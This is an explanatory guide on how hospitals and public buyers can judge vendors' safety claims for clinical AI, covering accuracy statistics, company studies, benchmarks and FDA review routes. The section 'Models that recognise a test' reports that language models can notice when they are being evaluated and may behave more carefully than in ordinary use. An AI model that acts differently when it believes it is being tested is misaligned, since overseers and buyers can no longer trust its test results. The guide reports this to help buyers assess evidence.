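# How buyers should evaluate vendor safety claims for AI in high-stakes settings

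## What vendors claim and what a buyer needs to know

Hospitals, police forces, schools and public offices use a growing number of artificial intelligence (AI) systems bought from vendors. These products read scans, warn of patients who are getting worse, draft clinical notes, screen visitors for weapons or sort applications for benefits. Mistakes in these settings can injure people or deprive them of their liberty or income. Vendors therefore make safety claims, which are statements that a product causes little harm, makes few dangerous errors or makes care safer. Buyers have to decide how far to trust these claims. Health care has the most evidence on them because regulators review many of its AI products and researchers publish tests of them.

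An invented example shows the difficulty. A company offers a hospital software that reads inpatients' electronic records and alerts nurses when a patient seems to be developing a serious infection. An assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then suggests what to do. In its sales presentation, the company promises safer wards and cites three pieces of evidence: "Validated with a leading university: 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity", "96% on medical licensing questions" and "Cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)".

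The university study tested whether the alert could tell infected from uninfected patients in the researchers' records. The licensing questions are a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, and the score measures the language model's performance, not the alert's. Clearance allows the company to market a device for a particular intended use, meaning the patients, users, setting and task for which it is sold. If the FDA cleared the alert for adults on general wards, the clearance does not cover its use for children, or the assistant. All three claims could be true and the hospital would still not know whether its wards will be safer.

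*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* examined companies that sell AI to veterinary practices and found that nearly 37% of the imaging vendors offered peer-reviewed evidence or performance figures. But these vendors frequently cited a study of one narrow task, such as spotting fluid around the lungs, while marketing a platform for dozens of other conditions.

### Four kinds of safety claim

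Most safety claims are about a system's accuracy on a test, its rate of dangerous errors, its legal status or its effect on patients. Evidence for one kind of claim is weak evidence for the others, but sales material often doesn't distinguish between them.

Test accuracy is how often a product gave the right answer on a set of cases that someone assembled, so its value depends on those cases. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written for physicians without technical training, lists among its warning signs the word "validated" with no explanation of how, and a single headline figure with no explanation of the trade-offs behind it.

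A product's accuracy doesn't show how often it makes dangerous errors, because it can be right very often and wrong where it matters most. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of dangerous errors in language models. It used 100 cases based on real requests for advice that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed. Language models were by then scoring near the top of standard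 tests of medical knowledge, so a buyer could not have used a 96% score on licensing questions to tell where a product fell in that range of error rates.

The absolute figures should be read with some care. The automated grader was strict and often scored advice as missing when a model had only implied it. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models.

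Error rates also depend on what one counts. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined notes that language models wrote from consultations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians in that study checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were hallucinations, or statements with no basis in the original material, and that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Because the rate is per sentence, a 30-sentence note would contain at least one hallucination about 36% of the time if such errors were independent. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Buyers can't use such rates to compare two products unless they know the unit and task behind each one.

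FDA clearance gives a company permission to sell a device, most often because the agency found it substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the American Medical Association's guide, clearance does not always require clinical testing. Clearance does show that someone outside the company has reviewed the product, but that review may have covered less than what the company is selling. In *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, Chauhan (2026), a family physician and former telehealth executive, tells buyers to compare the cleared use with the marketing word for word, because the two "differ very frequently". Chauhan also says that ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, fall outside device regulation.

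Hospitals care most about the effect on patients, which is also the hardest of the four to demonstrate. It requires comparing deaths, complications or delays with and without the product. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, advises clinicians to ask about a tool's documented accuracy and, separately, whether anyone has evaluated its impact on clinical outcomes.

A model can perform well without helping patients, because a member of staff has to see its output, believe it and act in time. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. The help improved their plans, but the physicians often left out the assistant's good suggestions and scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A vendor's results for its model alone therefore don't show how well doctors perform with it. Even this study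 graded written plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

An accurate prediction can also cause harm when it is self-fulfilling (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold treatment. If the patients then do badly because they weren't treated, anyone who checks the model will find it accurate.

### Who takes part in a purchase, and what they know

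*Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”* (Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues, 2026) studies purchasing at an American academic medical centre with about 1,200 beds. It divides a purchase into three stages: identifying a need and assessing whether a product could feasibly meet it, selecting a product, and implementing it.

Public buyers add formal steps to the purchasing process. In 2023 NHS England, the body that leads the National Health Service in England, began funding regional groups of hospitals to buy AI for chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of these groups. Each set up a panel, wrote a specification, received four to nine written bids, scored them against the specification and negotiated a contract. Hospitals then had to connect the product to their own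 systems and train their staff. The programme had expected contracts by November 2023, but the three groups studied most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024.

Five parties matter in most purchases. The vendor supplies the product and most of the evidence about it. A clinical lead, often the doctor who first wanted the tool, says what it must do and judges whether it would help. The procurement office runs the bidding and handles the contract. An AI committee, where there is one, decides whether the organisation should use the product and on what conditions. The regulator decides beforehand whether the vendor may market the device, and takes no part in the individual sale.

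*The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports from a workshop of NHS staff, vendors and regulatory specialists that clinicians often drive AI adoption without knowing how procurement works, and that procurement staff tend to come in late. Committees also vary. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the 150-hospital system CommonSpirit has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, which has turned down 17 proposed uses. Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, gave the task to its existing board committees instead. Small practices have no such committee. Chauhan cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 88% of physicians said validation by a trusted entity would make them comfortable adopting AI, and observes that private practices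 have no such entity to help them.

A vendor's engineers know what data trained the model, which tests they ran and where it tends to fail, while the buyer sees what the company chooses to show. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes public purchasers who often lack the capacity to evaluate a system, and vendors who invoke trade secrets to avoid disclosing algorithms and training data. Buying rules do not necessarily close this gap. The NHS's rules require evidence of safety, but *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* points out that they do not require full disclosure of proprietary datasets or training procedures. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 fact sheets that vendors had filled in for American local governments and found no performance results in 21 of them. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing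 the data.

Secrecy accounts for only part of this. Evans and colleagues heard that vendors hold back some information because they consider it commercially sensitive, and that buyers may take this for evasion. More documents do not help a buyer who cannot interpret them. Members of the NHS panels told Ramsay and colleagues that they had received too many documents, some too technical, and some members were not confident that they could tell one AI tender from another. Glover and colleagues suggest treating a vendor's failure to answer questions adequately as an early warning, a test that requires less expertise.

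No vendor can say before installation how its product will behave with this hospital's patients, records and staff, because that information does not exist until someone produces it.

### The statistical terms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a product flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, the invented alert flags 90 of every 100 infected patients and misses ten. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the product does not flag. With a specificity of 90%, the alert leaves 90 of every 100 uninfected patients unflagged and raises false alarms for the other ten.

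Both figures are calculated from patients whose illness status is already known, but a nurse looking at an alert doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill. The nurse needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of a product's alerts that are true cases. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider it more clinically relevant than sensitivity because it starts from the alert and gives the chance that the patient is ill.

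Many products calculate a risk for each patient and raise an alert above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, so a vendor can improve either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

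The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the model would then advise even the women at greatest risk against extensive surgery.

That altered model would have lost calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about one in five of them will have the event. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC on British and Irish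 operations stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. By the end of that period, it predicted an average risk of 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died.

The word "validated" can also refer to different tests. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population used to build it, but whose data were held back. External validation tests the finished model on patients from places that played no part in building it. A buyer should ask which places, because some researchers also use the term for tests on later patients at the original hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that even a good external result may not hold elsewhere or later, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They recommend local validation before use, which means testing the product on the buyer's own patients, records and workflow.

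### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition. The same software can produce impressive results in one group and disappointing results in another because prevalence differs. Suppose half the patients in the university study were infected, compared with 2% of patients on the hospital's wards. Sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both places.

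| Among 10,000 patients | Study, 50% ill | Wards, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 5,000 | 200 |
| True alerts | 4,500 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 20 |
| False alerts | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | about 15.5% |

On the wards the 9,800 patients without an infection produce 980 false alerts, a tenth of their number, and these swamp the 180 true ones. The general rule is:

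positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Nurses would answer more than six alerts for each infected patient they found. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.2%, with sensitivity unchanged, for half the alerts to be right. Overall accuracy hides this problem because the alert classifies 90% of patients correctly in both places. On the wards, a program that never raised an alert would classify 98% of patients correctly while missing every infection.

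In some studies, about half the patients are ill. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues used data on 894 women with ovarian tumours, of whom 434, or 49%, had a malignant one. At the threshold they used, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414, or 72%, had a malignant tumour. In a separate multicentre study that Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe, only 10% of patients at hospitals without a specialist cancer unit had a malignant tumour. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at such a hospital, about 23% of its flags would be correct. They might not stay the same, because the models in that study generally ranked patients less well at those hospitals than at the specialist centres.

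A product with a low positive predictive value may still be worth using. Six alerts for each true case may be acceptable if checking a patient takes two minutes and a missed infection can kill, but they are probably far too many if each alert leads to surgery. The American Medical Association's guide accepts more false alarms in emergency triage in order to miss fewer critical cases. A hospital can judge this trade-off only if it knows how common the condition was in the study and how common it is on its own wards. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, advises purchasers to find out which population a vendor used to calculate its figures, and warns that this information may not be readily available.

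### Six views on what to rely on

Buyers and their advisers disagree about where the missing information should come from. Some put published studies first and want results reported in enough detail for other researchers to criticise and repeat them. Some would rely on device regulators, who can demand evidence from a manufacturer that no single customer could obtain. Others would require vendors to state in a standard form what data they used, how they tested the product and where it fails. Those who favour testing on site argue that only the buyer's own patients, records and workflow can show how a product will behave there. Others would have specialist laboratories test products for many buyers at once, since few buyers have the staff to do it alone. Still others would rely on legal liability, arguing that vendors will claim only what they can support if they must put their claims in writing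 and pay when those claims prove false.

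## The case for relying on published studies

A published study sets out its method, so outsiders can check it, criticise it and try to repeat it. Vendors argue that buyers should rely on such studies even when a company ran them. Their first reason is the amount of data companies have, which no hospital can match when it is deciding whether to buy. American physicians put more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, a language-model product that answers clinical questions, according to Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Hippocratic AI sells an agent that talks to patients by telephone and draws on more than 115 million live patient interactions, as Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) report in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*.

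Large tests matter most for finding rare errors. If a product gives dangerous advice to one patient in 20,000, a hospital that tries it on 400 cases has about a 2% chance of seeing the error. A company that makes 100,000 test calls will probably see it several times and can correct the cause. Companies also increasingly run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the product, so a difference in results is probably due to the product rather than to who chose to use it.

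Vendors add that waiting harms patients too. Wu and colleagues make a similar point when they ask of harm from AI advice, "compared with what?" They found doing nothing riskier than any model's advice, but that finding doesn't describe a hospital that postpones a purchase, because its doctors go on treating patients. The vendors have stronger support from Wu and colleagues' randomised study, in which physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help.

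Buyers also often have little other evidence. Spichak, a correspondent for the journal publisher JMIR, describes a lack of independent evaluations of the AI models that clinicians regularly use, so a buyer who disregards company studies may have no others to consult.

### A company's staged test of its care agent

Hippocratic AI's agent, Polaris, handles calls about medication, test results, appointments and similar matters. One language model conducts the conversation, and more than thirty others check details such as doses or decide when a human should take over.

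Mukherjee and colleagues describe three stages of testing before the agent spoke to patients. In the first, 6,527 licensed American clinicians, 96% of them nurses, held 306,965 test conversations with the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own nurses then reviewed the flagged conversations and graded how serious each problem was. Physicians settled the difficult cases. The company corrected faults as it went, and over four versions the rate of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%, while the rate of advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. For Polaris 4.0, the newest version, the paper reports 99.90% correct advice, compared with 81.16% for human clinicians on equivalent tasks, and no advice that could have harmed anyone.

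Hippocratic AI wrote the paper, and the title page lists no other affiliation. The results may still be right, but the company chose the tasks, the comparison and the definition of an error. Only flagged conversations went on to the reviewers, so any mistake the first clinician overlooked would have counted as correct advice.

The 307,000 conversations are also weaker evidence on Polaris 4.0 than they look. The company's earlier account of this testing, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, covers versions only up to Polaris 3.0. Polaris 1.0 gave correct advice 96.79% of the time in that account but 93.23% in the later paper. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, put the number of clinicians at 6,234, about 300 fewer than in the later paper. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a regrading of old calls, but a buyer should ask for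 it.

### A randomised trial of visit preparation

Google tested a chatbot that helps patients get ready for a medical appointment. It asks about the patient's situation, explains what is likely to happen and draws up a list of questions for the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of this chatbot with a plain one. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their hidden instructions. All the authors work at Google Research, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The authors registered the trial and published the instructions in full, so others can repeat much of the study.

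Between November 2025 and May 2026, Google randomised 5,960 adults who used its health app. Only 1,656 started a conversation. After removing empty, off-topic and ineligible conversations, the researchers analysed 866 conversations by 802 people. Three primary care physicians, who did not know the study's design or which model had produced the answers, then judged a sample of 272 completed conversations.

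The physicians rated 67.2% of the agent's conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. Among patients who answered a survey right afterwards, 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's users. These are real gains in preparation, but the trial provides much less evidence on whether the visits went better, because only 59 people reported two weeks later that they had seen a clinician.

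The physicians rated the medical safety of every step favourably in 93.7% of the agent's conversations and 96.4% of the plain chatbot's. The difference was not statistically significant, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent is clinically safe. But only 83 of the conversations were with the plain chatbot. A rough 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from 8 percentage points worse for the agent to 3 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a real loss of safety. The physicians also saw only conversations that patients had finished, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have given up because the chatbot was performing badly.

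Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the physicians' ratings of the same conversations. A high satisfaction score, such as the 8.95 out of 10 that Mukherjee and colleagues report for Polaris, is therefore poor evidence that the advice was sound.

### Checks on a cited study

A buyer can put the same questions to any study that a vendor cites, whoever paid for it.

The study should cover the version on sale. A vendor that cites the 307,000 conversations as evidence for Polaris 4.0 fails this check, and Google's agents were research prototypes. Buyers cannot make this check for some products. Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, but OpenEvidence had no version number, so they could give only the date of the version they tested, 15 June 2026. A hospital that buys OpenEvidence six months later cannot tell from the paper how much the product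 has changed.

The study's task and users should also match the buyer's. Google's trial excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders, so a maternity clinic or a psychiatric service would learn little from it. Participants spoke English, owned Android phones and had volunteered for research. Stanford Medicine (2026) reviewed influential studies from 2025 and found several in which language models matched or outperformed physicians, but it treats performance outside controlled research as an open question. The same question has applied for years to alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

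A comparison is fair only if the buyer might really choose the alternative and the alternative had a proper chance to do well. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Polaris with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. They justify this by its wide use in voice agents, but a hospital buying in 2026 could have had a much stronger model. Google's plain chatbot was told not to give medical advice and had little guidance on preparing for a visit. That comparison is reasonable for testing whether the extra instructions help, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with a leaflet or a call from a nurse.

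The OpenEvidence study shows that many small choices can affect the result of a comparison. Its 149 physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of the general-purpose models. On questions from OpenEvidence's own users, its win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. On questions from HealthBench, a separate public benchmark, the margin shrank to 14.1 points. Longer answers also did better on accuracy, and GPT-5.5, which came last, gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

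*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result. One reviewer of the first draft found "fundamental flaws" in its design and claims but allowed that the basic observation might be right, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a later version. A buyer who had seen only one of these two studies would have had a clear answer and missed the disagreement.

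Judges should not know which product they are rating. Feng and colleagues hid the products' names from the physicians who judged them, put both answers in the same format and showed them in random order. They based their main result on answers without citations, because a product's citation style might reveal it. Polaris's testers knew whose agent they were talking to. Some studies replace human judges with language models, which are cheaper but can favour their own answers. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the same pairs of answers, with the names hidden, it rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians had.

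A percentage means little without its denominator, the number and kind of things counted. Polaris also fills in forms during calls, and company reviewers checked a random 2.5% of live calls for mistakes. In one period they corrected 0.117% of the fields but found at least one wrong field in 0.58% of the calls. Both figures are correct, but the second is about five times the first because it counts calls instead of fields. The paper's table of safety results for each version gives percentages without counts.

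A study should also report how many of the people invited to take part didn't finish. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit judges, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The company also helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but no author was affiliated with it, and the authors analysed the results without knowing which product was which. Half the judges already had OpenEvidence accounts. Among those who didn't, the product still came out ahead, but by a smaller margin.

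### Counting harm as well as accuracy

An accuracy score treats all mistakes alike, so a study should also count the mistakes that could have hurt someone, including missing advice. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harm from medical language models, separately scores commission harm, which comes from what a model says, and omission harm, which comes from what it leaves out. *IatroBench* registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. All six models tested had average omission scores between 0.79 and 2.28, where higher is worse. Commission scores were lower, below 0.5 for four of the six.

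Which model looks safer can depend on what a test counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for commission and Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.16, so a test that counted only harmful statements would favour GPT-5.2. Opus did better on omission, scoring 0.79 against GPT-5.2's 1.13. Opus was also the judge for these scores, so a buyer should give little weight to a small lead for Opus.

Wu and colleagues count both kinds of harm using physicians' ratings of possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A model commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the more serious the error. A vendor can use this method only if experts have agreed beforehand what good advice would contain, which is expensive but makes it possible to detect what a model leaves out.

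### When a study finds no dangerous errors

A vendor may report that its product made no dangerous errors in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. Suppose that the true rate of dangerous errors is *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no such error is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is usually taken as the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

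*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a product gives 400 answers without a dangerous error, its true rate of dangerous errors may still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%. A hospital that used the product for 10,000 patients a year could then expect up to 75 dangerous errors. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 cases, a vendor needs about 3,000 cases without one.

Mukherjee and colleagues do not state how many conversations the 0.00% rate of severe harm is based on, but the confidence interval around their 99.58% figure implies roughly 60,000. If none of those contained a severe error, by the same rule the true rate could still be as high as one in 20,000. Hippocratic AI's testing was large enough to establish a limit that no single hospital could establish before buying, but that limit would still allow up to 500 severe errors in the 10 million patient calls that the company reports.

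This calculation assumes that the judges notice every dangerous error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble ordinary use. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of their 100 cases, giving 1,100 items, but a model that fails on one version of a case is likely to fail on the others. A clean result on all 1,100 would therefore provide an amount of evidence much closer to that from 100 independent cases, which would allow a true rate of up to 3%.

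### Why a model's score is not the product's score

Many vendors build their products on a general-purpose language model from another company and add instructions, a search of medical sources and automatic checks. Their sales material may give the underlying model's score, like the 96% on licensing questions in the invented hospital's presentation. The additions can change the results so much that this score gives little idea of how the product will perform.

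*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much access to the relevant rule changes AI models' answers. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about the country's rules on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination, professional duties and urgent symptoms. Each question had one answer that a computer could check exactly. The 28 models answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule.

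Unaided, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions correctly. Supplying the relevant rule changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points. In 86% of the failures, the model was wrong unaided and right with the rule. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong unaided, 25 of them by giving the old rule, and all 28 got it right when given the new rule.

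A weak model that receives the right rule may do better than a strong model that relies on memory. It may also do worse, because a product might find an outdated rule or none at all, whereas Epstein always supplied the exact passage behind the correct answer. Epstein states that the benchmark does not evaluate products. In Epstein's experience, practices rarely learn which model their software uses, so many buyers could not look up its score.

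The answers need checking too. Epstein wrote them alone, and independent clinicians have not yet reviewed them. One answer came from a 2017 article that a newer guideline had replaced, and until Epstein corrected it, 19 models lost a mark for giving the current rule.

The two company studies also show this gap between model and product. Polaris's main model made errors about medication in 3.1% of cases when it worked alone, compared with 0.01% for the complete system. In Google's trial, different instructions raised the share of comprehensive conversations by 16.6 percentage points with the same model.

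Even a test of the finished product may not match what staff see on screen. Researchers usually send questions through an API, a connection that lets one program query another. Wu and colleagues also typed cases into clinical products by hand, and every product they tested both ways scored lower by hand than through the API. Some of the tests were weeks apart, so updates may explain part of the difference. A buyer should ask for results from the product as its own staff would use it.

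### Models that recognise a test

A language model can do well on a test because it has seen the questions before. To see what this looks like, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on the 30% of their cases that they had made public. It scored almost perfectly on those and much worse on the cases they had kept private. None of the models in their main results showed this pattern. A vendor that quotes a public benchmark should be able to say whether it also tested the product on unpublished questions.

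Models may also notice that they are being tested, even when the questions are new. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. OpenAI's technical report on one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and gives awareness of evaluation as one reason for caution. The card also has a section on cases in which a model reasons, in its written working, about how it will be graded.

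A model that is more careful when it recognises a test would make more errors in ordinary use than in the test. The findings on this effect come from general tests of how models behave, and they do not show how much, if at all, it changes medical advice. Exam questions and tidy descriptions of invented patients are probably easier to recognise as tests than the hurried questions doctors type between appointments. Error rates from audits of live use, such as Hippocratic AI's checks of completed forms, largely avoid the problem, but by then patients have already been exposed to the errors.

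## The case for relying on device regulators: the United States

A vendor chooses which of its studies to publish, but the FDA can require the maker of a medical device to submit test results, including unpublished ones, and can keep the device off the market until they arrive. Many hospitals and doctors would therefore like the FDA to decide once, for every buyer, whether a product is safe for a stated use, and to hold the maker accountable for how it performs afterwards.

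Provider groups made this case to the agency in October 2026, when it asked for comments on generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that the groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

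A year earlier, hospitals and medical groups had argued much the same about AI devices in general. They agreed that someone should monitor the devices after sale but said this was the manufacturers' job, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. They pointed to "black box" tools, whose workings a hospital cannot inspect, and to staff shortages at some hospitals.

A single review would also save a great deal of work. The American Hospital Association (2025) wrote to the FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other organisations. If each were left to test the same infection alert, they would mostly repeat one another's work, and the smallest would probably not test it at all. Even if one hospital found a fault, the maker would still have to correct it.

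How much a buyer can rely on the FDA depends on what the agency examined, which varies with the product's route to market. The FDA has not examined some clinical software at all.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of AI devices have three main ways to get permission to sell them.

Most AI devices use the 510(k) route. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For AI software, the evidence is often a test of accuracy on stored scans or records. The FDA can ask for clinical data but usually does not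 require a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with some clinical data. The FDA then sets conditions for that type of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, typically from trials. The FDA formally "approves" only these devices and "clears" those that go through the 510(k) route, so a vendor that calls a cleared product "FDA approved" is claiming a stricter review than the product received.

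*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Only 368 had public documents with any details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Where the documents gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only 31 devices had documents that described the demographics of the people tested, so a buyer could seldom check whether those people resembled its own patients.

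*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that the makers of 22.8% of the AI devices in its field reported no clinical testing and relied instead on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate. This can be reasonable when a company makes a small change to a well-tested product. But if the predicate also had little testing, the new device has the same gap, and so may later devices that use it as their predicate.

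Premarket review may also come to cover fewer products. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology responded to a petition to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review. This software detects or helps diagnose disease on scans, or moves urgent scans up the queue. Radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of authorised AI devices.

### Looking up a product

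A buyer should ask the vendor for the FDA number of the exact product on offer. It begins with K for a 510(k) clearance, DEN for a De Novo classification and P for premarket approval. Anyone can enter it in the FDA's public databases to find the maker, the device's name, the date of the decision and, in most cases, a summary of the evidence.

Searching for a device by name alone can turn up the wrong version. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* looked at 69 AI devices that detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. It found eight products that their makers had improved and resubmitted under the same name.

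The most useful part of the record is the "indications for use", the statement of what the FDA authorised the device to do and for whom. The buyer can set it beside the sales material line by line. For the invented infection alert, the comparison might look like this:

| | Authorised use | Sales claim |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults aged 18 or over | "Every inpatient" |
| Setting | General wards | "From the emergency department to intensive care" |
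| Task | Prompts a clinician to assess the patient | "Detects infection before your staff can" |
| Product | The alert | The alert and the AI assistant |

Every row in the table shows a gap. For example, the FDA has not reviewed the alert for intensive care, where most patients have abnormal heart rates and blood results whether or not they are infected. A prompt to assess someone is also not a diagnosis, so the hospital could not safely assume that a patient without an alert is well. The buyer should ask the vendor for a separate FDA number covering the assistant, or for the legal reason it does not need one.

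Some vendors describe themselves as "FDA registered". Device companies have to register their premises and list their products with the agency, but registration involves no review of whether a product works.

### Changes authorised in advance

Software makers often update their products, so a device may change after the FDA has reviewed it. Ordinarily, a maker needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance. The maker describes each planned change, specifies the test method and the required result, and assesses the risks. It can then release those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

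The maker of the infection alert might plan to retrain its model each year on recent records. Its plan could require the new version to reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a fixed set of cases from several hospitals. Only a version that reached both figures could go out to customers. Extending the alert to children would change its intended use and require a new review.

According to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first of these plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. The plans make it easier to correct a model whose performance is slipping, but a hospital may end up running a version that the FDA never examined individually and that may have a different alert rate. A buyer can ask to see the planned changes and require the vendor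 to give notice of each update, along with its test results.

### Software outside device law

In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. This is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The exclusion applies only if a product meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
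2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health-care professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not rely primarily on the software.

A program might help a clinic doctor choose a drug for high blood pressure. It reads the patient's age, diagnoses and current medicines from the record, lists the suitable drugs, and shows the guideline passage and patient details behind each one. The doctor has time to read this information and disagree. This program meets all four criteria, so the FDA does not regulate it as a device.

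The infection alert falls under device law. It fails the fourth criterion because it warns a nurse about a condition that can kill within hours, and the nurse has to act before anyone could work through the model's reasoning. If it also analyses the continuous signal from a bedside monitor, it fails the first criterion as well.

Small changes to a product can determine whether it counts as a device. The blood pressure program would become a device if it also analysed photographs of the retina. It would lose this exclusion if the company sold it to patients, because the third criterion covers only advice to professionals.

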